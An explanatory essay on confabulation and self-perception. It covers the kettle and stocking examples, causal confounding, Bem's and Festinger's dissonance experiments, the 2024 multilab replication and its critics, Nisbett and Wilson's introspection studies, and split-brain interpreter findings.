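# Self-perception and confabulated self-narratives: how false accounts of past choices can guide later action

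## What it means for a false account of oneself to guide action

People are often wrong about why they did what they did. They infer their attitudes partly from their own behavior, and when asked to explain a choice, they give sincere reasons even when something else caused it. They keep these explanations and may act on them later. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how often this happens and how much later behavior it explains. The same questions now arise for language models, which take their own earlier output as input when they generate more.

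In a hypothetical case, a shopper picks one of four kettles on a store shelf because it is nearest the door. If the staff had put another kettle in that spot, she would have taken that one. When a friend asks why she picked her kettle, she sincerely answers that she cares about quality and that it is well made. A month later she needs a toaster and pays extra for the better-built one.

An attitude is a fairly lasting favorable or unfavorable evaluation of something, such as a liking for well-made goods. The shopper's self-narrative is her account of what she did, why she did it and what kind of person that makes her. Her explanation for choosing the kettle is a confabulation, a sincere explanation or memory that does not rest on the real cause or event. If she had known about the shelf and still said "quality", she would have been lying.

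Strijbos and de Bruin (2015), in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping*, trace the word "confabulation" to neurology, where Bonhoeffer, Pick and Wernicke used it over a century ago for the false memory reports of patients with Korsakoff's amnesia, a severe memory disorder. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes such a patient, Henry, whose frontal brain damage has impaired his memory. Henry says correctly that he has a wife and four children, but he also says he has been married for four months, when it has been 30 years. When someone asks how he has four children after four months of marriage, he replies that they are adopted, which is also false. According to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, some patients are so sure of their false memories that they act on those memories and resist correction.

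False accounts clearly guide these patients' actions, but it is harder to tell whether the shopper's account guides hers. Bortolotti sees the same pattern in the shopper's kind of confabulation as in Henry's, in which a sincere speaker cannot access the relevant information and fills the gap with something plausible. But the shopper's memory works, and she is unaware of a cause that introspection does not reveal. Her mistake is small and ordinary, and it could easily have no consequences.

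Philosophers call something epiphenomenal if a process produces it but it has no effect on what happens next. The standard example, from Thomas Huxley in 1874, is a locomotive's steam whistle, which the engine sounds but which does nothing to move the train. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) covers the thesis that all mental events are epiphenomenal. The doubt about the shopper is much narrower, since one can believe that plans and decisions move people and still suspect that explanations after the fact have no effect on what they do. The neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod held that consciousness comes too late to start an action and serves mainly to justify it afterwards. Even if he was right, an explanation of one action could still affect the next.

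### Three questions

Discussions of confabulation tend to run three things together.

1. Truth: is the account right about what caused the past act?
2. Effect: does giving or accepting the account change later acts? Such a change is a downstream effect.
3. Content: if there is a downstream effect, does it come from what the account says, or only from repeating it, from extra exposure to the thing chosen, or from wanting to look consistent?

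Being false and being confabulated are different faults in an account of oneself. Bortolotti prefers to define confabulation by its poor grounds, since a person without access to the evidence can still arrive at the truth by accident. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* makes a parallel argument about memory, against the usual definition of confabulation as false memory.

Bortolotti distinguishes the cases using three imaginary people who each choose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and say they chose it because it was the brightest. Sylvia did choose it because she believed it was the brightest, so her explanation is accurate and only her belief about the stockings is false. Roberto chose by position without knowing it, so his explanation is a confabulation. Swati also chose by position, but she takes "why?" as a request for a good reason and isn't trying to name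 a cause. The kettle shopper is like Roberto, except that her kettle may actually be well made. If it is, her claim about the kettle is true and she is wrong only about why she chose it.

That difference also matters to the question of effect. If she pays more for the toaster, she may be acting on a belief about herself (that she cares about quality) or about products (that well-made appliances are worth the money). Both beliefs could come from the same short answer to a friend, but only the belief about herself makes this a case of a self-narrative guiding action.

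Bortolotti is cautious about whether false explanations affect later choices. She writes that such explanations place single choices in a wider narrative, which people use to make sense of past behavior and to predict and even direct future behavior. Yet she also says that nobody knows whether people who said they chose stockings for their texture would pick the softest pair next time. Strijbos and de Bruin add that the adequacy of a self-description depends partly on whether the speaker lives up to it. On their view, the shopper's remark could be wrong about the kettle and still become a fair description of her, but only if it changes what she does. Finding out whether it does requires evidence about her later behavior.

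### The causal structure

Some notation keeps the questions apart.

- C is the real cause of the past act (the kettle's place on the shelf).
- A is the act (buying the kettle).
- R is the reason the person gives (its quality).
- N is the account, "R produced A".
- B is the later act (paying more for the toaster).

In the store, C caused A. N is false because R did not cause A, but N can still affect B, just as a false fire alarm can empty a building. Its effect on B depends on the shopper believing N or having committed herself to it, and she can do either whether or not N is true.

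N can cause B even though N has causes of its own, such as the friend's question and common ideas about why people buy kettles. *Do Conscious Thoughts Cause Behavior?* (Baumeister, Masicampo and Vohs, 2011) illustrates this with an analogy from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a match lights a fuse and the fuse still sets off the bomb. N can also cause B without being enough to produce it alone. She needs money, a store and a reason to want a toaster, but most causes depend on other conditions too. *On the Necessity of Consciousness for Sophisticated Human Action* (Baumeister, Lau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a murder, where the intention is not enough without a weapon and an opportunity, but there would often have been no murder if the intention had been absent.

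A good objection is that something else may have produced both N and B. Suppose the shopper has liked well-made things for years, and call this standing taste H. It played no part in the kettle purchase, because the shelf had already determined her choice. But H made "quality" the answer that came to mind when her friend asked, and a month later it led her to pay for the better toaster. In this case H → N and H → B, with no arrow from N to B. To an observer, this looks exactly like a false account guiding later action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a familiar example of this pattern: storms regularly follow a falling barometer, but the barometer does not cause them. Even the statement "if the barometer had not fallen, there would have been no storm" may be true, because the barometer and the storm both depend on the weather.

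A made-up example shows how large the illusion can be. In it, 1,000 shoppers all take the kettle by the door because of where it stands, and half of them have the taste H. Of those with H, 80 percent explain their choice by the kettle's quality and 60 percent pay extra for the toaster. Of the rest, 20 percent give the quality explanation and 10 percent pay extra. Within each half, giving that explanation and paying extra are unrelated. A researcher who sorts the shoppers by their explanations will still find that 50 percent of those who cited quality paid extra, against 20 percent of everyone else, even though N had no effect on anyone.

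The philosopher David Papineau states the general relation with probabilities. In the example N and B go together overall:

P(N and B) = 0.25, while P(N) × P(B) = 0.175.

Among shoppers with the taste H the link disappears:

P(N and B | H) = 0.48 = P(N | H) × P(B | H).

Philosophers say that H "screens off" N from B. A researcher who had measured H could compare cases with the same H and see that the account had no effect on B, but common causes often go unmeasured.

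A past choice can also change later behavior without the person's account of it having any effect. The shopper may learn that paying for quality is worth it because the kettle works well. Or she may infer from buying a good kettle that she likes good kettles, as in the psychologist Daryl Bem's theory of self-perception, and her answer to the friend may only report that inference.

### What the evidence must do

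*Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a cause as a handle on its effect. A falling barometer needle predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one. To find out whether a person's account of a past act causes their later behavior, an experimenter therefore has to vary only the account, hold the act and the person's prior preferences fixed, and measure what people do later.

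With random assignment, chance decides who gives which account, so people with the taste H end up in every group in about the same proportion. In the made-up store, if a coin toss decides who gives the quality account, 35 percent of each group pays extra for the toaster, and the 30-point gap disappears. Any sizable gap that remained would be evidence that N → B is real.

Holding A fixed is just as important, and researchers overlook it more easily. The 2011 review by Baumeister and colleagues describes a study in which people who had agreed to help a foreign student later gave less to charity than people who had not been asked. The researchers concluded that doing a good deed gives people license to be less generous afterwards. That may be so, but the two groups differed in what they had done as well as in what they could tell themselves about it. Another experiment in the review, by Lisa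 Libby and her colleagues, comes closer to holding A fixed, because everyone recalled the same kind of event and only the way of recalling it differed. Participants remembered a time when they had been socially awkward, picturing it either through their own eyes or as an onlooker would. Those who took the onlooker's view behaved less awkwardly in a later conversation, apparently because they saw themselves as having changed more since the event. But the memories were presumably real, so the experiment provides little evidence about false accounts.

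The later action also has to be actual behavior. Baumeister and colleagues excluded answers to "what would you do?" because these may be only weakly related to what people do, and they only reluctantly accepted people's reports of their own conduct. A shopper who has just said that she values quality will probably rate quality higher on a questionnaire, but this could be one statement affecting another.

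To test whether the content of an account matters, an experimenter has to compare it with a different account, not just with no account. Baumeister and colleagues accept either comparison as evidence that a thought has effects. If shoppers who explain buying a kettle by its quality later spend more than shoppers who explain nothing, the reason could be that explaining made them look longer at kettles. That reason is a poor explanation if they also spend more than shoppers who explained the same purchase by its low price, with the same effort and the same number of words. They may still spend more because they want to look consistent with what they said. To separate out that motive, the later choice should be made in private or in front of people who never heard the account.

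Confabulation is harder to study than most kinds of thought because a researcher can tell half the participants to say "I value quality", but a sentence said on instruction is not a sincere explanation. If participants choose their own reasons, those reasons reveal their tastes, which could also influence their later choices. Researchers can instead mislead everyone about the past act in the same way and then ask a randomly chosen half to explain it. The card-swap experiments, in which people defend a choice they did not make, made designs of this kind possible. The request to explain may still change several things at once, such as attention, time spent and a feeling of commitment, and Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 4*, identifies eight structural sources of bias that can persist even in randomized experiments.

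Researchers usually report the result as a standardized effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. The pooled standard deviation measures how much individuals vary within the groups. If shoppers who gave the quality account spent 46 dollars on the toaster on average, the others spent 42, and the standard deviation was 10, then *d* is 0.4. By a convention from the statistician Jacob Cohen, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though the *Veterinarians’ brief guide to confidence intervals, standardized effect size* notes that Cohen saw a risk in applying these labels across different fields. Because *d* compares groups, it can't show whether this particular shopper would have bought the cheaper toaster if her friend had never asked.

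## How people infer their attitudes from their own behavior

Even if her friend had never asked, the kettle shopper could have inferred from her purchase that she likes well-made things. Daryl Bem argued in 1967 that people work out many of their attitudes this way. He thought that when people state their own attitudes, they are making the same kind of judgment they make about other people's.

Bem put the theory into two propositions in 1972, which Greenwald (1975), in *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories*, quotes. In close paraphrase:

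1. People come to "know" their attitudes, emotions and other internal states partly by inference, from "observations of their own overt behavior and/or the circumstances" in which they act.
2. "To the extent that internal cues are weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable", a person is in effect no better placed than an outside observer, who has only the external cues to go on.

The qualifications "partly" and "to the extent that" allow for people having some inner evidence about their own states. Someone with a migraine knows that her head hurts without observing her own behavior. But people often have little inner evidence about their milder attitudes. Bem's example was a man who, when asked whether he likes brown bread, answers that he guesses he does, since he is always eating it. His wife could give the same answer for the same reason.

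### From act to attitude

The man starts from the fact that he eats brown bread most days. He then considers whether his circumstances might explain it. Perhaps the canteen at work serves no other kind, or his doctor has told him to eat more fiber. If so, he infers less about his own taste, because the canteen or the doctor is enough to explain what he eats. This is called discounting. If he finds no such explanation, he concludes that he likes brown bread. He may do all this in an instant, without putting any of it into words.

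Bayes' rule makes discounting exact. The numbers here are invented for illustration, and Bem did not state his theory in this form. Suppose that 30 percent of people enjoy a certain task. Someone who has just done it tells a stranger that it was enjoyable, and gets either a small or a large payment for saying so. How likely is it that the speaker really enjoyed it? The rule is

odds after the remark = odds before × P(remark | enjoyed it) / P(remark | did not enjoy it).

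| | Small payment | Large payment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the remark from someone who enjoyed the task | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Chance of the remark from someone who did not | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Ratio of the two | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Chance that the speaker enjoyed the task | 56% | 32% |

Nearly everyone makes the remark for the large payment, so it is weak evidence of enjoyment, and the estimated probability of enjoyment stays close to 30 percent. When the payment is small, the same remark almost doubles that estimate.

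Bem's condition about internal cues affects the starting estimate. An outside observer, or a speaker with only a vague impression of the task, might start at 30 percent. A speaker who vividly remembers being bored might start at 2 percent, and making the remark for small pay would then raise the estimate only to about 6 percent.

The inference can also go wrong when the arithmetic is correct. Suppose the stranger is hard to refuse, so that 85 percent of people who disliked the task would praise it even for the small payment. Replacing 0.30 with 0.85 lowers the probability that the speaker liked the task from 56 percent to 31 percent. A speaker who underestimates this pressure will stay at 56 percent and overestimate how much she enjoyed the task. The kettle shopper has the same problem, because she can't adjust for the shelf's influence if she doesn't know about it.

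### One dollar and twenty dollars

Bem built his theory to explain the result of an experiment that Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959, which other psychologists already had an explanation for. Male students spent an hour on two very dull tasks, filling and emptying a tray of spools and then turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter told some of them that his usual assistant had not turned up. He offered them either $1 or $20, a large sum at the time, to tell the next participant, a woman secretly working for him, that the tasks were interesting and enjoyable. A control group did the tasks but told nobody anything about them.

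Afterwards an interviewer, who appeared to have no connection with the experiment, asked all the students how enjoyable the tasks had been on a scale from −5 to +5. With 20 students in each group, the means were:

- control group: −0.45
- 20 dollars: −0.05
- 1 dollar: +1.35

The students who received 1 dollar were again the most positive when asked whether they would take part in a similar experiment, scoring +1.20 compared with −0.25 for the 20-dollar group and −0.62 for the controls. This result surprised psychologists who expected larger rewards to produce larger changes, as Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues explain in the textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance*.

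Festinger explained this result with his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel an unpleasant tension when two of their thoughts conflict. For a student in the experiment, "the task was boring" conflicts with "I said it was fun." Twenty dollars is a good reason to lie, but one dollar is not, so a student paid one dollar eases the tension by deciding that the task was fairly interesting.

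Bem thought the result could be explained without the tension. He had 75 undergraduates listen to a recording that described the tasks. Two of the three groups also heard a student accept money, 1 dollar in one group and 20 dollars in the other, and then praise the tasks to the woman. The listeners estimated the student's real attitude on the same scale. They put the control student at −1.57, the 20-dollar student at −1.96 and the 1-dollar student at +0.52. The listeners had told no lie and had nothing to feel tense about, yet the 1-dollar student's attitude was again rated much more favorable than the other two.

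The match shows that inference from behavior and pay can produce the pattern, although it doesn't show that the original students reasoned this way. If they did, most of them reasoned badly. Very few students refused the experimenter's request, even for a dollar, so it must have put considerable pressure on them. On Bem's reading, the 1-dollar students failed to notice how much pressure there was and formed a false account of their own past experience, without explaining themselves to anyone or intending to deceive.

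Critics objected that the students, unlike the listeners, could remember how they had felt before they spoke. In 1970, Bem and H. Keith McConnell took up this objection by asking students how much control students should have over the courses their university offered. A week later they had the students write essays against their own view, then asked some of them to recall what they had said the week before. Students given a choice about writing the essay had moved toward its position. They also remembered their earlier attitude as the same as their new one, and so were unaware of having changed.

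If people can't recall their old view, they know no more about it than the listeners did, and no memory contradicts the new attitude. Forgetting fits both theories, though, because a person who has eased a tension by changing her mind might also misremember her original view. The experiment was also small, with 48 participants according to *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), which tabulated the samples of 104 essay experiments. The experiment ended with the students' reports of their attitudes, so it can't show whether a misremembered attitude led anyone to act differently.

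### Inference or discomfort

The two theories predict the same attitudes in the 1-dollar experiment, so researchers looked for a procedure where the predictions would differ. Mark Snyder and Ebbe Ebbesen in 1972, and Michael Ross and Ronald Shulman in 1973, thought they could do this by making some participants more aware of their initial attitudes. Snyder and Ebbesen had students organize their thoughts on student control of the curriculum before writing an essay against it. Ross and Shulman reminded students, after the essay, of what they had said a week earlier.

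Two studies, one by Snyder and Ebbesen and one by Ross and Shulman, tested dissonance theory against self-perception theory by reminding people of their initial attitudes. Both pairs reasoned that the reminder should produce more attitude change if dissonance theory is right, because it sharpens the conflict between attitude and behavior, and less if self-perception theory is right, because it strengthens people's internal cues to their attitudes. Snyder and Ebbesen's results fit self-perception theory better, and Ross and Shulman's fit dissonance theory. Greenwald thought the contradictory results mattered less than the reasoning behind the predictions, because he could derive the opposite prediction from each theory.

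According to dissonance theory, people who want to ease a conflict between their thoughts change whichever one is easiest to change. An attitude that someone has just thought through may be firmer and so could change less. Self-perception theory could predict the opposite, which Greenwald illustrated with a demonstrator carrying a sign that supports abortion. An observer who learns that the demonstrator is a priest, known for years as an opponent of legal abortion, may infer stronger support than she would from anyone else with the same sign. In Bayesian terms, the priest's known opposition makes the act much less likely unless he has changed his mind. A student who keeps her old view clearly in mind could reason about her own essay in the same way, and could therefore change more.

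Greenwald argues more broadly that in some fields, the link between a concept and the procedure that produces it is firm enough for a failed prediction to count against the theory. In others, researchers can conclude that they used the wrong procedure and keep the theory. His example is B. F. Skinner's definition of a reinforcer as an event that makes the response before it more likely. If food fails to do this, it was not a reinforcer, so the failure does not count against the definition.

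Anthony Greenwald argued that self-perception theory and dissonance theory could each explain any result about people's stated attitudes, so no experiment of this kind could decide between them. Bem had written that if outside observers failed to match the participants' ratings, this would not count against self-perception theory, since the observers might have received the wrong cues. Elliot Aronson had proposed predicting dissonance by asking people what they would expect to happen in a situation and then violating that expectation. But people may guess wrongly what they would expect of themselves, and they can also reduce dissonance in a way the experimenter didn't measure. Bem and McConnell had themselves said that the choice between the theories was a matter of loyalty or aesthetics.

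Greenwald made an exception for evidence about arousal, which might still count because dissonance theory involves a bodily state of tension and self-perception theory does not. Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper had published an experiment of this kind in 1974. Participants took a capsule of harmless powder. The experimenters told one group that it would make them tense, another that it would relax them, and a third that it would do nothing. In what seemed to be a separate study, the participants wrote an essay supporting a campus ban on inflammatory speakers, which they opposed. Only half had a clear choice about writing it.

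If tension drives the change, people who can blame it on the capsule have no need to change their minds. People who expect to feel relaxed should find their tension especially hard to explain and change the most. The mean support for the ban, on a 31-point scale, matched these predictions among those with a choice:

- told the capsule would make them tense: 3.40
- told it would do nothing: 9.10
- told it would relax them: 13.40

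Participants without a choice scored between 3.50 and 4.70 whatever they had been told about the capsule, and a comparison group that wrote no essay scored 2.30. It is hard to see why what people are told about a capsule should matter if they only infer their attitudes from their behavior and its circumstances.

Fazio, Zanna and Cooper proposed in 1977 that dissonance theory and self-perception theory explain different cases of attitude change. They had students write an essay for a position that differed slightly from their own but was still acceptable to them, or for one that they rejected. In both cases, students who freely chose to write the essay shifted their attitudes toward the position they argued. Some students had been told that the booth they sat in might make them feel tense. Among those who argued for a position they rejected, this warning eliminated the shift, as dissonance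 theory predicts if they blamed the booth for their tension. It made no difference among those who argued for an acceptable position, so they appeared to have inferred their attitudes from the essay without feeling tension.

This division fits Bem's second proposition. A person who is mildly in favor of something may have no strong inner evidence about whether she favors it a little or a fair amount, so she can infer the answer from her own behavior. She has plenty of evidence, however, that she opposes what she rejects. The support for this reconciliation comes from very small samples. By Sleegers and colleagues' count, Zanna and Cooper had 10 participants per group and Fazio and his colleagues had 8. The average across the essay experiments in their survey was about 17. An 80 percent chance of detecting a typical effect in social psychology (*d* = 0.43) requires 86 per group, more than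 any of the earlier experiments had.

### The 2024 replication

Dissonance theory and self-perception theory both predict that people who feel free to choose whether to argue against their own attitude will end up closer to the position they argued for than people who are told to do it. A large experiment can test this prediction cleanly. In the 1960s, researchers began to vary choice instead of pay in induced-compliance experiments, which lead people to act against their attitudes. They asked some participants to argue against their own attitude as a favor that was entirely up to them, and instructed others to do it. An instruction justifies the act, which reduces dissonance. It also explains the act, so self-observers should discount the act as evidence of their attitude.

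Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They based the study on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper with 30 students who opposed an alcohol ban on campus. Ten argued for the ban by choice, ten argued for it on instruction, and ten argued against it by choice. That experiment found a very large effect (*d* = 2.40). The replication was a Registered Report, so reviewers approved the design and main analyses before anyone collected data. The team calculated that it needed at least 1,760 people for a 95 percent chance of detecting much smaller effects, around *d* = 0.20 to 0.25.

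In most laboratories the topic was a rise in tuition fees. Participants read that a university committee was considering the rise and had already gathered arguments against it. Two of the three groups wrote only arguments in favor, which the committee would supposedly use in its decision. The experimenter simply told the low-choice group to begin. In the high-choice group, the experimenter said that taking part was voluntary and "completely up to you", waited for the participant to agree, and handed over a consent form to sign. A third group heard the same words about choice but wrote about other policies that future committees should look into. Everyone had three to five minutes to write. Participants then rated the fee rise on a scale from 1 to 9, and in 37 laboratories they had also rated it at least a week earlier.

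After exclusions, 3,822 people remained for the main analysis of attitudes. The groups' mean scores were:

| | For the rise, high choice | For the rise, low choice | Other policies, high choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Attitude to the rise, before (1–9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Attitude to the rise, after (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Uncomfortable while writing (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
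| Conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The reminder about choice made participants feel much freer (*d* = 0.77) but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. The difference in attitudes between high and low choice was *d* = −0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04, so any positive effect of choice was at most very small. Earlier meta-analyses of induced compliance had estimated the typical effect at 0.51 and 0.81.

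People who argued for the rise ended up more favorable to it than people who wrote about other policies (*d* = 0.26), whether or not anyone had stressed their freedom. The effect was modest, and on average they still strongly opposed the rise. Their attitudes moved by about one point, but those of the group that wrote about other policies also moved by about half a point, which may reflect reading about the proposal or answering the question a second time. About half of the change among people who argued for the rise was therefore not due to arguing for it.

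Earlier researchers usually left out people who refused to write or who slipped in an argument for their real opinion. Vaidis and colleagues point out that these people probably hold the strongest views and would have changed least, so leaving them out makes a positive result more likely. The team kept them in the main analysis. When it excluded these 390 people, the difference between high and low choice was still close to zero (*d* = 0.015), and the effects did not vary significantly among laboratories.

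Writing the essay may have changed people's attitudes in at least three ways. They may have eased a conflict between the essay and their beliefs, as in dissonance theory. They may have looked at what they wrote and inferred that they were less opposed to a fee rise than they had thought. Or they may have persuaded themselves, because they spent several minutes thinking of reasons for the rise and some of those reasons were good. Self-persuasion requires no inference about oneself. To separate it from self-perception, an experimenter would have to compare people who wrote the arguments with people who only read them, and the replication had no reading-only group.

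Vaidis and colleagues argue that the extra discomfort and conflict in the essay groups contradict a self-perception explanation, since Bem's theory involves neither. This argument is weak, because people may feel uncomfortable while writing and still infer their attitude from what they wrote. The team's further analyses also give little support to discomfort as the cause. Among high-choice essay writers, those who felt more uncomfortable or conflicted were less favorable to the rise afterwards. Controlling for these feelings also widened the gap between the essay group and the group that wrote about other policies, whereas the gap should have shrunk if the feelings had produced it.

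The lack of a choice effect is a problem for both theories. Dissonance theorists had treated free choice as essential in this kind of experiment. Bem limited his theory to cases where internal cues are weak or ambiguous, so its supporters can argue that it does not apply here. The team chose the fee rise partly because students cared about it and disliked it, and few students need to consult their behavior to know how they feel about paying more. But Bem offered his theory as an explanation of experiments in which people argued for things they opposed, and supporters who now exclude such cases give up much of the evidence that made the theory attractive. The replication did not test milder attitudes, where Fazio and his colleagues placed self-perception, so it remains open whether discounting works on them.

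### Replies to the replication

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who work on dissonance theory, replied in 2024 that the low-choice group had not felt unfree, since its average of 4.44 was near the middle of the scale. People who feel moderately free may also experience dissonance, in which case both groups would change their attitudes. Sleegers and colleagues, several of whom had led the replication, agreed that the average was higher than in most earlier studies. But they found nine studies with even higher averages in the low-choice group, and the researchers who ran those studies had all interpreted their results as support for the theory. Nobody has established whether attitude change rises steadily with felt freedom or appears only above some threshold. If it rises steadily, a two-point difference in felt freedom should have produced at least a small difference in attitudes.

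Another objection was that participants might have blamed their tension on the COVID-19 pandemic, just as Zanna and Cooper's participants blamed the capsule. Sleegers and colleagues answered that this should also have removed the effect of the essay, and it did not. Critics also suggested that a short filler task before the essay might have made the issue seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues replied that dissonance would then hardly ever occur in daily life, where people are nearly always busy with something else beforehand. They claimed only to have failed to reproduce one of dissonance theory's main experimental methods, not to have refuted the theory.

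The Harmon-Joneses returned to the subject in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a post that QOSHE republished. They ask why anyone would choose to replicate the 1983 paper when only one of its two experiments had found the predicted change in attitude. This is a fair criticism of the choice, but it also weakens the older evidence, because the effect was unreliable in a paper that dissonance researchers had long cited in its favor. The Harmon-Joneses also cite dissonance studies that use other methods, and one in which the stated attitudes of a language model, GPT-4o, shifted after it wrote an essay. Another team has registered a plan, *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, to use the replication data from 18 countries to test whether the effects depend on culture and on how people define themselves.

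The most direct challenge, Pauer, Linne and Erb's *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (2024), reanalyzes the replication's own data, grouping participants by how much freedom they reported instead of by the instructions they had received. Among people who had argued for the rise, only those who reported high freedom brought their attitudes into line with the essay, as both theories predict. But participants had not been randomly assigned to feel free, so other differences between them could explain the result. Sleegers and colleagues suggest that students with strong opinions may have felt less free while writing and also been less likely to change their minds. They add that among people who wrote about other policies, those who reported more freedom had less favorable attitudes to the rise, and it is unclear how dissonance theory would explain that.

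Participants rated how free they had been to choose after they had stated their attitude to the fee rise. A student who had just rated the rise more favorably than she expected might have concluded that she had written the essay willingly. Her report of having had a choice would then have resulted from her new attitude and could not have caused it.

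## How people explain choices whose causes they do not know

A student who says how free she felt to write an essay is reporting a cause of her own behavior that she may be poorly placed to know. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. Yet people answer questions about those processes fluently. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that they do this by applying theories about what usually causes what, most of which they share with everyone around them.

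Suppose someone asks a woman why she enjoyed a party, and she says she liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that she asked herself why people enjoy parties, found a plausible answer, and at most checked that her worst enemies weren't among the guests, rather than recalling what caused her enjoyment. To her this feels like introspection. Her answer will be right only if the real cause is one that people find plausible, so this way of explaining choices would miss a cause nobody suspects, such as the effect of a kettle's place on a shelf on a shopper's choice.

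### Stockings, detergents and a job applicant

Nisbett and Wilson's best-known evidence came from a failed experiment. They ran what looked like consumer surveys in shops, hoping to influence how people judged clothes by changing the smell. The smell made no difference, but the position of the clothes did. In one survey, 52 passersby chose the best-quality pair from four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

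The pairs did not differ in quality, so something else produced the imbalance. But nobody can tell which shoppers it affected, since some who took the right-most pair would have taken it anyway. It is also unclear how position had its effect. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that shoppers look along a row and hold off choosing until they have seen the later items. In 2014, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks used this suggestion to object that a shopper who compares each pair with the one before, and keeps the later one unless it seems worse, will often end up on the right and still be correct to say that she judged by quality. She would be more like Bortolotti's Sylvia, who thought her pair was the brightest, than like Roberto, who chose by position without knowing it.

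In another experiment, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorize pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, among other things. Memorizing the related pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. These explanations may have been true for about half of those who gave an expected answer, because 10 percent would have given it without the word pairs.

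People also named plausible causes that had no effect. Students who watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall rated the film about the same as students who watched in quiet, but 55 percent of those who heard the saw said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

If people explain their choices using shared theories about what influences them, a stranger with the same theories should explain those choices just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long job application. They varied five facts about the applicant, such as whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during her interview. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Other women, who never saw the application, guessed how such facts would affect their own ratings. The researchers correlated both sets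 of answers with the facts' real effects on the readers' ratings. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

| Rating of the applicant | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | .99 | .94 |
| Likable | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathetic | .84 | .14 |
| Flexible | .77 | .11 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, where everybody knows what ought to count, but the observers were just as accurate (.98). On the other ratings, the readers did no better than chance, and their mistakes resembled the observers' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

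This result is weaker than it looks. The researchers averaged the reports and correlated the averages over only five facts, so one unusual fact could change a correlation a lot. Averaging can also hide individual readers who knew what had influenced them. Critics argued that several of the studies used unsuitable statistical tests, and when they reanalyzed the job-applicant data, they found clear evidence that readers had some access to their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had mostly chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

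Nisbett and Wilson also noticed that people's behavior can change without a matching change in what they say about themselves. In a 1967 experiment by Valins and Ray, people who were afraid of snakes heard sounds they believed were their own heartbeat. The heartbeat sped up when they saw a warning of an electric shock but not when they saw pictures of snakes. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were not their heartbeat, but they did not say they were any less afraid. Nisbett and Wilson found the same pattern in most of the comparable studies they reviewed. This is a problem for the view that the account people give of themselves is what changes their behavior.

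### Reports on current thought

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that a person usually knows more than any observer about her attention, sensations, emotions and plans. They limited their conclusion to questions that people answer seconds or minutes after the event.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that someone who thinks aloud while solving a problem only voices what has her attention at that moment, so she needs no theory about causes. In 2011 Ericsson, Mark Fox and Ryan Best combined 94 studies comparing people who talked during a task with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud hardly changed how well people did, but instructions to describe or explain their thoughts did. This suggests that explaining adds something to the thinking it is supposed to describe, though it doesn't prove that thinking aloud gives an accurate report.

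*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) draws a related distinction between the causes of a decision and the process of deciding, and applies it to the stocking study. A shopper may know that she looked at each pair and chose the last, without knowing what made her choose it. This distinction fairly limits what the study shows about introspection, but it does not justify the shoppers' explanations, since "because it was the sheerest" is a claim about a cause.

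### The split-brain experiments

In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied how a person explained acts whose real causes the researchers knew. They worked with patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the thick band of nerve fibers that joins the two halves of the brain, to control severe epilepsy. Each half sees the opposite side of a person's view and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people only the left half can speak. After the operation, a picture shown briefly on the left therefore reaches only the right half, which usually cannot talk about it.

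The best-known split-brain patient studied by Gazzaniga and his colleagues was a teenager they called P.S. They showed him a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When asked why, he answered without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He had picked the shovel because of the snow, but the left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, had not seen the snow. Gazzaniga concluded that the left half contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of whatever the person does.

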